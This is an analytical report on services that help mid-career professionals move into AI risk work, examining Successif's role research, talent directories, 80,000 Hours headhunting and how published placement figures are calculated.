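A strategy document can reveal work that an organisation plans but hasn't yet hired for. Someone who already does a job can explain what they do each week, which job adverts often leave out. Legal news can point to jobs before they are advertised, since a law requiring outside audits of AI systems would create work for auditors. Interviews are probably the least useful source for spotting new kinds of job, because people tend to recommend what their own organisation does. When Successif described this research in October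 2023, it didn't give the number of interviews or explain how it decides that a role is "high-leverage", its term for the roles that could do most to reduce catastrophic risk.

For each role, Successif also builds a theory of change, an account of how the work would lead to the intended result. A research manager, for example, keeps a research team's projects on track and often does no research. The manager takes over a senior researcher's planning and staff problems, so the senior researcher can supervise more junior researchers, who produce more work on AI safety. If AI companies use that work, their systems become safer. Writing out the steps makes it easier to see where the argument might fail. The weakest step is probably the last, because companies may ignore the research.

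### What the database records

Successif keeps its findings in an internal database with five kinds of information about each role. This invented entry for a research manager shows what each field could contain.

| Field | Invented entry for a research manager |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Plan projects with researchers, notice when one stalls, support junior staff, report to funders |
| Skills and background | Several years of managing people or projects, and enough knowledge of AI safety to follow a research discussion |
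| Organisations where the role could matter most | Research groups in which a few senior researchers supervise many junior ones |
| Common interview questions | "A researcher has made no progress for a month. What do you do?" |
| Way to assess fit | Help a researcher plan a small project for two weeks, then ask whether it went better as a result |

The school principal who received an offer as a research manager would probably recognise most of these tasks. Principals already manage people, so the main gap would be knowledge of AI safety, and the adviser could suggest reading to fill it. The two of them could also rehearse the interview question.

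The field on how to assess fit may be the most valuable, because people can't easily tell from a job description whether they would be good at the job. It is also the easiest to get wrong. Successif could check its tests by comparing people's results with how they performed in the job a year later, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

### What Successif keeps private

In October 2023, Successif published part of the database as a report on its website. It withheld the rest because it didn't want to help "non-impact oriented individuals" get the same jobs.

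That reason is strongest for the interview questions and the tests of fit. Someone who only wanted the salary could use them to prepare convincing answers about AI risk. But Successif's own advisees can rehearse the questions too. An advisee who has done so will look better than an equally good candidate who hasn't, and the employer will learn less from the interview. If the advisee was the best candidate anyway, this does little harm, but otherwise the employer may hire the wrong person.

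The reason for withholding information is much weaker for tasks, skills and suitable organisations. Employers put most of this information in their adverts, and 80,000 Hours publishes long, free career reviews. Withholding a list of roles therefore gives little protection against people with other motives.

Outsiders can't correct Successif's advice when they can't see it. If they could, a hiring manager might notice that it still recommends a role that employers have stopped filling, or a researcher might object to one of its theories of change. 80,000 Hours invited suggestions for improving its career review of fieldbuilding when it posted the review on the effective altruism movement's forum. Successif talks to experts, but it chooses them, and they may never see the finished entries.

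Advisees have the most to lose from a mistake, since some of them give up a secure job partly because of this research. Successif could publish the name of every role it recommends, its reasoning and the date of the last check, while keeping the interview questions and tests private. That would address most of its concern and still let outsiders check the advice.

Alongside the report, Successif announced plans for self-guided training units on AI media advocacy, AI policy advocacy, AI policy analysis and AI governance research, which give some idea of the work it had in mind. Successif called these career tracks, but it designed the two advocacy courses for researchers and policy analysts who wanted to explain their findings to journalists or negotiate with policymakers. Those courses taught skills useful in a research job and did not necessarily lead to a job in advocacy. Successif also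 deliberately left out material that other organisations already taught well, so the list isn't a ranking of roles.

### The main destinations

As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists nine AI-focused career paths: governance and policy, technical safety research, fieldbuilding, security, hardware, China-related work, macrostrategy research, advocacy and grantmaking. Fieldbuilding means helping the field grow, for example by training newcomers. Macrostrategy is research on the largest questions about how the world should handle advanced AI. Operations management and journalism appear separately among its other top paths.

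Research and engineering roles cover the technical work of making AI systems safe. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the leading AI companies separate the job of testing new safety ideas from the job of building them into products. The second job requires senior software engineering skills, because a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the product worse at coding or following instructions. The companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ for this work, so an experienced engineer from outside may have to join in an ordinary engineering role and move across later.

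Policy and governance jobs exist in governments, think-tanks and companies, and some have conditions that advising cannot change. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, most federal roles require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly. Skill at building relationships matters as much as subject knowledge. The hours are long and job security is low, which will rule them out for some people with families. 80,000 Hours also thinks these roles carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance paths.

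Security specialists have an easier switch, at least in the content of the work, which is protecting AI systems from theft and attack. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* describes the methods and mindset as similar to those of conventional information security, though AI also requires new techniques. 80,000 Hours tells people with security experience that this work may be the best thing they can do.

Research management and operations suit people whose main skill is getting an organisation to work well. Operations includes finance, recruitment and events, and one of its senior roles is chief of staff, which involves helping a director run the organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* argues that the field needs "seasoned executors" with good strategic judgement, and that the best candidates are often later in their careers. Those candidates have less time for courses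 and networking. Unlike researchers, they also have few tangible outputs that demonstrate their judgement in a job application, since their achievements may be things like reorganising a hospital department.

Communication includes writing for the public, dealing with the press and campaigning. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* recommends advocacy to pragmatic people with strong social or communication skills and some relevant experience. It argues that research papers don't guarantee the right people will act, so somebody has to build relationships with decision-makers.

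### Changing occupation or only employer

The principal was one of four advisees whom Successif used in 2025 to show that career changes are often far from linear.

| Previous occupation | New role | Type of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| School principal | Research manager | AI governance think-tank |
| Engineer | Communication | Technical AI risk organisation |
| Digital designer | Project director | AI alignment organisation |
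| Consultant | Research manager | Technical AI risk organisation |

None of the four took a job as a researcher. Three took or were offered work that is mainly organising other people's projects, a skill many professions teach. The engineer's move into communication also makes sense, since someone who understands technical work can explain it. Successif presumably chose these cases because they are striking, and it didn't report how long the moves took or how many similar people failed.

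Other advisees, such as machine-learning engineers, product managers and operations associates, changed only their employer. This move is probably easier because the employer can judge the candidate's record directly. An organisation hiring someone to run payroll can see that an applicant has done it for ten years, but it has to guess whether a designer can direct a project.

AI risk organisations employ accountants and engineers, but they have few or no posts for nurses and head teachers, who have to identify which part of their work carries over and persuade an employer that it does. An adviser who knows the available roles is more useful to them than to an accountant or engineer, because a search for their current job title will find little or nothing.

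### Stepping stones

If a direct move isn't possible, Successif may recommend a stepping stone, such as an ordinary auditing job that prepares someone to audit AI systems. But the person may never make the second move. After two years the auditor may have a promotion, a higher salary and colleagues they like, and may have lost touch with the people they knew in AI. The plan also depends on a suitable post appearing at the right time.

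Suppose an accountant has a 15% chance of getting an AI auditing job now, and would have a 40% chance after two years of ordinary auditing. The detour gives better odds only if more than 37.5% of people in this position still apply after the two years. If only a third do, the overall chance is about 13%, slightly worse than applying now. Successif doesn't appear to have published how many of its advisees still apply after a detour like this.

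The accountant could instead do both, applying now and taking the ordinary job only after a rejection. On the same figures, this gives a total chance of about 26%, as long as the first rejection doesn't count against them later. An adviser could also agree a date with the accountant to review the plan, so that staying would at least be a deliberate decision.

The case for working outside AI safety first is stronger when the field can't teach the missing skill. MATS Research found that many technically strong candidates for governance work don't understand how government institutions operate, and that much of this knowledge comes only from working in or alongside them. In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Barnes reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025) that one to three years of general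 policy experience is plenty. A civil servant with 15 years in government would therefore gain little from more of it. The leaders also recommended start-ups as a place to learn operations, engineering and how to work fast.

Paid programmes offer a shorter route into the field. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals; the Longitude DC Intensive, a Washington programme for technical people moving into policy; and a London track of the GovAI fellowship for professionals in communications, policy, operations and programme management. These programmes keep participants in contact with the field, so they are less likely to drift away from it than someone in an ordinary auditing job. But getting into one can be as hard as getting a job. cleverhack cites an estimate that selective full-time research programmes accept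 about 3% to 10% of applicants.

How long someone can reasonably spend preparing for AI risk work depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Todd considers scenarios ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone has to plan around the shortest timeline. A senior official has much more influence today than a new graduate, and so gives up more by spending two years preparing. Preparatory steps therefore generally make less sense for the people Successif serves than for students.

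### What employers advertise

Vacancies are the simplest measure of demand. 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026, and tagged them with the main skills they required. Many had more than one tag, and leadership posts can also appear in the other columns.

| Skill | All postings | Large AI companies (645 postings) | Leadership posts (349 postings) |
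|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |

Research is the most common requirement overall, but few leadership posts are tagged for it, while just over half call for management. That fits Successif's examples, in which people from other professions mostly end up coordinating work. The figures for operations are somewhat too high, because until mid-2024 the operations tag also covered strategy.

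The bank compliance lawyer from earlier sections would find few jobs tagged "legal". Only 44 of the 3,654 postings had that tag, or just over one a month. Most of those also had the policy tag, so the lawyer should look at policy jobs too.

These counts don't independently support 80,000 Hours' advice, because 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list. The rise in policy postings after mid-2023 in its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) coincided with its decision to rank AI governance and policy at the top of its career list. It may have found more policy jobs partly because it was looking harder for them. It also acknowledges that it knows non-profits best and could be missing good roles elsewhere. Average monthly AI postings rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024, and some of that growth may also reflect better searching.

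A field can have many vacancies without a shortage of candidates. According to BlueDot Impact's event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, research postings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other postings often attract only a few. If 30 qualified people apply for each research post and three for each operations post, an average qualified applicant has a one in 30 chance of getting a given research post and a one in three chance of getting a given operations post, even if there are many more research posts. BlueDot Impact was promoting a session on how to enter non-research jobs, so it had a reason to emphasise the gap.

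### What employers find hard to get

Barnes and Todd asked their 38 leaders which people they struggled to find. The leaders named good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand the AI context. Advisers can help an experienced manager become a credible chief of staff. They can't change anyone's citizenship, but they can ask every advisee about citizenship and languages, which a mid-career professional may not think to mention when applying for management jobs.

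The MATS Research interviews point to a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few junior people well, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to take on more juniors. It then looks for people who need little supervision, which ought to favour experienced applicants.

But "senior" in these interviews mostly means senior in AI safety research. MATS Research considers research taste perhaps the most essential skill, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and plan projects of a sensible size without constant guidance. A consultant with 20 years of experience doesn't have this in a field they have just entered. They could free up some of a senior researcher's time as a research manager, but they couldn't replace that researcher. An experienced machine-learning scientist comes much closer to being able to.

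MATS Research also found growing demand for people it calls amplifiers, who support research, run projects across organisations and turn technical findings into action. Successif's two research managers fit that description well. The finding rests on impressions from interviews rather than a count, and the interviews covered governance less thoroughly than technical work.

Evidence on age and experience is mixed. 80,000 Hours found that most AI postings were for people with one to nine years of experience, and fewer were for senior people. It often hears from employers who are eager to hire someone with decades of experience, and suspects that these employers fill many such jobs without advertising. But Barnes concluded from the survey that people don't need ten or more years of experience to contribute. Several leaders thought that a BlueDot course or fellowship could give someone with one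 to three years of relevant experience enough AI context for jobs outside technical research.

Employers may want a few very experienced people for posts they don't advertise, while filling most ordinary vacancies with much younger people. If so, somebody with 25 years of experience should spend more time meeting directors than reading job boards, whereas somebody with six years can reasonably do both.

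### Where the advice and the demand differ

Successif, 80,000 Hours and the employers largely agree that people without a technical background can be useful, especially if they have management skills. They also agree that newcomers should show their work in public. The leaders in the 2025 survey strongly recommended publishing projects and writing, and Successif recommends building a portfolio.

Security is the clearest gap between Successif's public examples and the vacancies. Almost half the postings at large AI companies required it, but Successif's four changes of occupation and 2023 training tracks don't include it. Successif may well recommend security jobs in its private database, but outsiders can't check. A network engineer who reads only the public material could easily overlook security work, which may be their best option.

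Half of Successif's training tracks covered media and policy advocacy, but only about 7% of the postings on the 80,000 Hours job board required outreach skills. The share was about 21% at non-profits, so prospects depend heavily on the type of employer. 80,000 Hours expects there may be more communication jobs in future.

When judging candidates, the organisations that MATS Research interviewed gave most weight to having worked with someone, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust. Ordinary references counted for little, and one complaint was that every professor calls their students brilliant. A glowing reference from a hospital or a bank probably counts for little too, because the employer doesn't know who wrote it. This supports Successif's emphasis on networking, but a short project with someone in the field may help more than another 20 introductory calls.

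AI is changing which jobs are worth preparing for. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Experienced engineers already get more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because they notice when the code is badly designed. This is encouraging for mid-career engineers, but the change in hiring is a forecast, and MATS Research told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well the previous forecasts, from 2024, had held up.

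## Talent directories and employer matching

Someone who knows which jobs would suit them still needs an employer to notice them. High Impact Professionals first tried recruiting for a few employers with fully remote vacancies. It then built a talent directory, which it opened in April 2023.

### What candidates enter and how recruiters search

High Impact Professionals' launch announcement, *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers* (2023), says recruiters can see each candidate's causes of interest, years of experience, availability, and CV or LinkedIn page. They can also see how many staff and how much money the candidate has managed, and how long the candidate has engaged with effective altruism. The figures for staff and money help experienced people from other fields. For example, a school principal who has managed 60 teachers and a budget of several million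 would appear in a search for managers, even with no experience in AI.

Candidates choose how widely to share their profiles. When High Impact Professionals began collecting profiles, it asked for consent to let staff search them on behalf of employers and pass details to partner recruiters, who were not to forward them. With further consent, it could also list a person publicly on its website. Candidates can withdraw their consent at any time. A public listing is riskier for someone with a job than for a student, because their current employer might see it.

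Recruiters apply for access to a password-protected portal, which at launch had more candidates and features than the public page. They can filter candidates by type and level of experience, causes, location, familiarity with effective altruism and other details. For example, a think-tank hiring a research manager could search for people in London with ten years' experience, an interest in AI safety and a record of managing staff. It would then read the matching profiles, contact the best few candidates and invite them into its normal hiring process. High Impact Professionals asks both recruiters and candidates to report any hires.

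The directory has uses besides filling paid jobs. At launch, it included separate lists of people who wanted to join a board, volunteer, or find collaborators for a new project.

### Profiles and confirmed hires

The directory has grown quickly, according to counts High Impact Professionals published at launch, for 2024, in September 2025 and for all of 2025.

| Date | Profiles | Organisations using it | Confirmed hires so far |
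|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | about 600 | over 20 | not given |
| End of 2024 | over 3,000 | 194 | not given |
| September 2025 | over 4,000 | not given | 22 |
| End of 2025 | over 4,500 | over 290 | not given |

The directory had roughly 30 profiles per organisation at launch and about 15 at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Competition among candidates may therefore not have worsened as the directory grew, though some of those organisations may have looked only once.

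The 22 hires amount to roughly one for every 200 profiles. Even if each hire was at a different organisation, about nine in ten of the organisations had no confirmed hire.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because High Impact Professionals often learns of a hire long afterwards and presumably never learns of some. A recruiter might find someone in the directory, contact them on LinkedIn and hire them six months later, when nobody remembers where the name came from. About 1,000 of the profiles were also less than nine months old, so those people had had little time to find work. Others may have wanted only a board seat or some volunteering.

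But only a very large error in the count would change what a job seeker should do. Five times as many hires would still be only 110 among more than 4,000 profiles, or less than 3%. At those odds, a profile is worth half an hour of work, but it isn't a reason to cut back on applications or networking.

High Impact Professionals doesn't appear to have published how many of the 22 hires went into AI risk work. The directory's sign-up notice lists a dozen causes, from AI safety and information security to animal welfare and climate change. If a third of the hires were in AI, that would be about seven people in two and a half years. The organisation's summary of 2025 has no newer total and mentions only "early evidence" of hires and fellowships.

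### Top Candidates

Some profiles carry a "Top Candidate" label, which marks people who got far in another employer's hiring process, often to the final round, but weren't hired. According to *More Sharing of Top Candidates* (Friedrich, 2025), High Impact Professionals gives each employer a private link to send to the strongest candidates it has turned down. Candidates choose whether to use the link and add themselves, so the employer doesn't hand over anyone's data. Some employers have put the link in their standard rejection email for finalists so they don't have to remember to send it.

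A recruiter can learn more from this label than from a profile, because another employer has already tested the person. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article based on interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and people who hire or place them, gives examples of misleading CVs. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs. At another organisation, people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone whose background was a less obvious match did very well.

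Reaching an employer's final round can be much stronger evidence of ability than having an attractive directory profile, because writing a good profile is much easier than getting through several interviews and a work test. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in ten people in the directory could do a certain job well. If 80% of them and 50% of everyone else have attractive profiles, only about 15% of the people with attractive profiles could do the job. If a similar employer's final round would include 30% of the capable people and 1% of the others, about 77% of its finalists could do it.

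A label showing that a candidate nearly got another job is most useful when the two jobs are alike. Someone who nearly got a job running events may know nothing about policy. The label also doesn't show the recruiter why the first employer said no. If employers share blind spots, they will recommend the same kind of person to one another.

There is a good argument for the Top Candidate label, but no evidence yet that it gets people jobs. By September 2025 the directory had more than 200 Top Candidates from over 40 employers, but Friedrich had not heard of any hires made through the label. That isn't very surprising, because 200 people would produce about one confirmed hire at the directory's overall rate, and most of them had joined only that year. Many employers also didn't know the feature existed.

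Asking for the link still takes a rejected finalist almost no effort. A failed application that took 20 hours would at least leave something other employers can see.

### Matching by Successif and High Impact Professionals

Successif's opportunity matching serves employers as well as advisees. In 2023, it offered to search for candidates when an organisation had a hard-to-fill vacancy. It also asked organisations working on AI to tell it about projects they had never hired for because the work needed unusual skills.

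Projects like these may suit experienced outsiders better than advertised jobs. A think-tank designing a system for reporting AI accidents might want to know how hospitals get staff to report mistakes. It probably wouldn't advertise a post for that, and a hospital risk manager wouldn't think to look for one. If Successif had advised such a manager, it could introduce the two. Successif also offered to let its trainees take on organisations' research ideas as final projects, which would give the trainees work to show.

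Successif has only about 200 advisees to choose from, so it may know just one or two people who fit an employer's request, or none. But its advisers already know the advisees' skills and constraints, so they should suggest fewer people who would turn the job down. Successif doesn't appear to have published how many of its matches led to a job.

High Impact Professionals also makes referrals. Employers can send it a job description, and it replies with suitable participants from its group course and other strong candidates it knows. Organisations that want unpaid help can ask to see its "Volunteer Match Doc", which lists skilled people from the course.

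Volunteering could be a good way in, since the employers whom MATS Research interviewed gave a lot of weight to having worked with a candidate. However, a small organisation may not have time to explain the task and check the result. One seasoned professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* offered to volunteer and still found it hard to get in. A list of organisations that have asked for volunteers should make this problem less likely.

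### Headhunting at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours runs the largest of these matching services. In 2019 and 2020, it held about 534 calls with potential candidates and drew up lists of names for roughly 174 roles. Employers later hired about 23 people from those lists. In 2021, it put most of this work on hold so that it could advise more people. When it later considered hiring someone to expand the service, its *Expression of interest* described finding candidates through its advisers' network.

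The service now relies much more on software. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* reported in August 2026 that the service had a database of more than 16,000 candidates and had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. It serves organisations trying to make advanced AI go well, so it is closer to AI risk work than High Impact Professionals' directory is.

80,000 Hours' job advertisement *Headhunting Associate / Specialist* describes a typical search. A headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes about whom they want, then uses Claude to write a rubric for judging candidates. The headhunter reviews the 100 to 300 people who rank highest, sends the manager the best of them, and uses the manager's comments to improve the next list. The whole process takes two to five hours. The manager is then responsible for persuading people to apply and deciding whom to hire.

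In the second quarter of 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted its suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, or about 11 times per search. According to 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, there is a one in six chance that the person who gets the job is on the team's list. If employers filled all 187 roles, about 31 of the hires would come from the lists, or roughly one for every 65 messages.

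Thirty-one hires from one quarter's searches would be high compared with the roughly 40 placements since 2025. The difference is probably partly because hiring takes months and the number of searches had just risen by 51% from the previous quarter. Some people on the lists may also have applied without the service's help, so 80,000 Hours may not count them as placements.

The success rate is now 17%, not much higher than the older method's rate of about 13% in 2019 and 2020 (23 hires from 174 lists). The comparison is rough because the lists varied a lot in quality, with the team spending a few minutes on some and up to a month on others. The main improvement seems to be that a headhunter can now do five or more searches in a week.

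Roughly half of the people employers hire for these roles were never in the database, and for the most important searches the share is closer to two-thirds. If half of those hired were in the database but only a sixth were on the list, then a third were in the database but left off the list, so the service missed two of every three hires it could have suggested. 80,000 Hours says this can happen when it doesn't know enough about someone's experience, strengths or interests.

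People from other professions are probably easier to miss, because a job title like "deputy head of nursing" doesn't look much like "operations lead". Anyone who gives 80,000 Hours their details should state how many people they have managed, what they have built or fixed, and which kinds of job they would accept.

### Open directories compared with selective referral

An open directory is easy to expand, because each extra profile adds little work for whoever runs it and recruiters do the reading. Combining records from many sources takes more work. 80,000 Hours spent about a quarter of its recruiting team's capacity on this over 2019 and 2020, and abandoned one project after several months of work.

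Referral costs more per search, but not much more. The midpoint of the advertised salary range for a London headhunter at 80,000 Hours is about £96,000. At five searches a week for 46 weeks, the headhunter would do 230 searches a year, at around £420 each. If one search in six finds the person who gets the job, each such hire costs about £2,500, excluding software and management.

Talent directories and employer matching both save employers time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post. Reading each for five minutes would take about 56 hours, before any interviews. A director would understandably prefer a list of ten names from someone they trust.

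Many employers ask for lists of candidates. *Building a high talent density organization*, which a member of the AI safety organisation SaferAI wrote as advice for the rest of the team, recommends asking Successif, 80,000 Hours and others for shortlists. It also recommends going through employees' contacts and asking well-connected people, preferably in conversation, who is best at a specific skill. The next step is to ask the people they name the same question. The writer doubted this would work but has since had many calls with people who didn't want the job and suggested others. *Hiring Specialist*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists handling other organisations' requests for recommendations as part of the work.

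Personal recommendations can only reach people whom someone in the network already knows. This is unfair to newcomers, and employers also lose out if the best candidate for a job is, for example, a hospital manager who has never met anyone in AI safety. An open directory can include that manager.

But recruiters won't necessarily see experienced professionals listed in the directory, especially if the search filters for familiarity with effective altruism. A manager with 20 years' experience who first read about the movement last month wouldn't appear in a search for people who know it well, and would never find out. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, several people on the hiring side described screening questions that depended on going to the right events, joining the right programmes or knowing the right vocabulary. In a comment on the article, someone with more than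 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for the field. A recruiter who believes this can quickly filter out people with government experience.

I think a recommendation from an adviser is the better remedy for this kind of prejudice, because the adviser can explain what the person did in government and why it matters for the job. Someone with no contacts can get such a recommendation by applying to Successif, but Successif's screening then affects who gets recommended to employers as well as who gets advice.

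Privacy is harder to compare. More than 290 organisations use the directory, and if one of them has copied a candidate's details, withdrawing consent won't delete the copy. With a referral, fewer people see the details, but the candidate may not know what the adviser said about them.

Sharing applicants' details informally can also involve manual work and repeated questions. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, Singh (2026) describes looking for candidates for a programme called Frame. Singh had to ask another organisation for its list of applicants who had agreed to share their details, search it by hand and export the right names. Those people then had to fill in Frame's own form, which repeated some basic questions. In *What happens after the career advice*, Anaeli V. (2026) also noticed the repetition after applying for dozens of operations jobs in six months, and proposed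 a common application for similar roles.

One attempt to fix this is Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants that several organisations in the United States are now testing. Its owner, Kairos, mainly trains people early in their careers, so the database may include few experienced professionals at first. Kairos hopes it will become the usual place to look for candidates. Candidates will be able to see everything on their profile, add to it, or leave the database. That access would matter a great deal if most employers used the database, because without it a single unfair comment could count against someone in every application.

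## Published placement figures and how they are calculated

High Impact Professionals appears to be the only service for experienced professionals that publishes both how many people have taken a programme and how many of them have since changed careers. It updates the figures for its six-week course, the Impact Accelerator Program, in most of its calls for applications.

| Published | Rounds included | Participants | Moved into a high-impact career | Share | Taking other steps |
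|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First two | 49 | 16 | 33% | 16 |
| Late 2024 | First three | 95 | 26 | 27% | 43 |
| Spring 2025 | First four | 143 | 38 | 27% | 70 |
| September 2025 | 2024 rounds only | 130 | 43 | 33% | not given |
| January 2026 | First seven | 359 | 76 | 21% | 167 |
| May 2026 | First seven | 359 | 79 | 22% | 160 |
| September 2026 | First nine | 569 | 97 | 17% | 215 |

People "taking other steps" haven't moved but are doing something concrete towards it, such as skilled volunteering.

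The first row comes from the 2024 funding request, and High Impact Professionals repeated the 33% in *Fall 2024 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals*. *Winter 2025 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* gives a lower share, 27%, as does *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program* from spring 2025. The September 2025 row covers only people who joined in 2024. High Impact Professionals counted 130 of them in that month's memo but 122 in its annual summary, so the share could be 33% or 35%.

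The wording hardly changes from one call to the next, but High Impact Professionals doesn't appear to have published a definition of a high-impact career. When a donor to the funding request asked what the term meant, the organisation's director, Friedrich, replied that she looked forward to discussing it. The examples are broad and include joining GiveWell, which researches charities, and starting a company to fund donations, which may take years to produce any.

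### Why the share fell

The most recent drop, from 22% to 17%, occurred mostly because many of the new participants had little time to change jobs. Between May and September 2026, the totals grew by 210 participants and 18 moves. The second of the two new rounds began on 13 July and finished about a month before the September deadline for applications, so few of its members could have found a new job. The share for the first seven rounds would be 22% if all 18 moves came from the new rounds and 27% if none did, so it did not fall unless High Impact Professionals removed some of the earlier moves from its count in the meantime.

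The share who had moved or were taking other steps also dropped, from 67% to 55%. This drop is more surprising, because people can start volunteering within weeks and the course encourages them to act before it ends. But High Impact Professionals follows up with each group one and two months after the course, so it probably had little information about the July round.

Timing is a weaker explanation for the earlier drop, from 33% to 22%. High Impact Professionals reports that its 2023 pilot round had around 20 participants and led to 5 moves. Together with the 43 moves from the 2024 rounds, that makes about 48 for the first four rounds, or roughly a third of the participants. *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program*, the May 2026 call for applications, gives a total of 79 moves, which leaves about 31 among the 216 people who joined in 2025, or 14%.

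Those 216 people had all finished the course by late January 2026, when *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (Friedrich and Wasteson Wallén, 2026) gave the number who had completed it. They therefore had at least three months to find work, and many had much longer. The first three rounds had already reached 27% in late 2024, a few months after the third round. The 2025 participants seem to have moved more slowly.

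Corrections account for part of the difference. In its summary of 2025, High Impact Professionals said it had removed a small number of career transitions that "did not ultimately materialise". If five of the 48 early moves were among them, the 2025 participants would have made 36 moves, which is still only 17%. The summary also mentions new assumptions about the value of giving pledges, but no change in what counts as a career transition.

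Other explanations are guesses. Rounds also grew in 2025, so High Impact Professionals may have admitted people with weaker prospects or lost touch with more participants afterwards. It planned to improve its follow-up of former participants in 2026, which makes lost contact more plausible. Jobs may also have become harder to get.

Someone joining the course now could reasonably expect 15% to 33% of their group to change careers within about a year, counting moves into any cause.

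### Totals across programmes and services

High Impact Professionals also gives yearly totals that include hires through its talent directory. These totals keep rising after the year ends. Late in 2024, it reported at least 20 career changes for that year, and it later raised this to 36 in its annual summary. By September 2025, it counted 43 career changes among the 2024 course participants alone. Some of these participants probably changed careers in 2025, and others may have done so earlier but reported it late. The 2025 total of more than 50 may rise in the same way.

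High Impact Professionals set a 2025 target of 35 career changes on a budget of $136,000, or 50 on a budget of $191,000. Reaching the higher target is a better sign than a total with no target, although the organization also decides which career changes count.

The totals don't match exactly. High Impact Professionals counted more than 60 moves in *HIP is hiring a Director of Programs* (July 2025). *High Impact Professionals*, a profile by Giving What We Can, the non-profit that runs the giving pledges, gives a total of 88 as of 2025. Adding the 76 course participants to the directory's 22 hires makes 98, but some people may have taken the course and then found their job through the directory. The profile isn't independent confirmation, since Giving What We Can repeats the organisation's own figure and says that it doesn't evaluate individual charities.

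Other services count different things, which makes it misleading to rank them by their totals.

| Service and period | Total | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Impact Professionals, 2024 | 36 | Career changes through any of its programmes | not given |
| High Impact Professionals, 2025 | over 50 | Career changes through any of its programmes | not given |
| 80,000 Hours job board, 2024 | 142 | People who found an opportunity there, including volunteering and grants | not given |
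| 80,000 Hours candidate searches, 2023 to mid-2025 | 24 | Placements on which the search had some effect | 491 searches |
| Probably Good, late 2024 to May 2026 | over 85 | People it helped move into impactful careers | not given |
| Successif, to July 2025 | not given | No published definition | over 200 advisees |

80,000 Hours thinks its job board could have led to up to three times as many placements as it knows about. Its figure for candidate searches is stricter than most. It counted 24 placements, or about one for every 20 searches, and singled out 15 from the first half of 2025 in which the employer wasn't already considering the person and the person hadn't applied another way. Its more recent figure of one in six is much higher, partly because it includes anyone on the list who got the job, even people the employer might have found anyway.

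Even in the 15 cases that meet the stricter test, the employer might have hired its second choice instead. 80,000 Hours says these roles probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise, but the fact that an employer wasn't considering a particular person doesn't show that it would have left the post empty.

Probably Good's total grew 17-fold to 85, according to *We grew ~10x last year* (2026), so the total for its previous evaluation period was about five. It also held more than 500 advising calls over the same period as the 85. Dividing 85 by 500 wouldn't give a success rate for advising, because some of the 85 people had presumably used only the job board or the written guides, and some people may have had more than one call. Probably Good also reports more than 190 changes of career plan, which are much easier to achieve than changes of job. Its main audience is students and people early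 in their careers, according to Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026), so its figures are weak evidence about outcomes for people with 15 years' experience.

Successif has published examples of successful advisees but no placement rate. Its 2025 article refers to practices that "supported a majority of advisees in their transition success". This could mean that most advisees changed careers, or that most of those who changed careers had used the practices, and the article gives no number for either.

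Successif's main known funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), hasn't published placement figures for it either. *Successif Career Advising (2024)* records a recommended grant of $1,149,000 over two years but gives no outcomes, though the funder may well have seen private figures. The grant comes to about $575,000 a year, nearly four times what High Impact Professionals seems to have spent in 2025, so a public count of Successif's placements would be especially useful.

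None of these services appears to publish a total for experienced professionals who moved into AI risk work. The closest figure is the 24 placements from 80,000 Hours' candidate searches, which cover AI safety and governance and some related roles, but it includes people at any career stage. High Impact Professionals mentions "roles in AI Safety" without counting them. If between a fifth and a half of its 97 course participants who moved had gone into AI, the total would be roughly 19 to 49 people over about three years.

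One of its case studies also shows why such a count would be hard. A participant returned to AI safety after three years away and got a contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy, forecasting AI risks and planning for different scenarios. They later co-founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or moral status. The Utah contract is clearly AI risk work, but Eleos AI is mainly concerned with harm to AI systems, so a service would need a rule for counting jobs like this.

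### How career changes become dollars

High Impact Professionals estimated that its work in 2025 had a counterfactual impact of $2.5 million, or 16.2 times its cost. A counterfactual estimate is meant to exclude what would have happened without the organisation.

For each career change, High Impact Professionals estimates the value of the role over a year, makes two downward adjustments, and adds up the result over 2.5 years:

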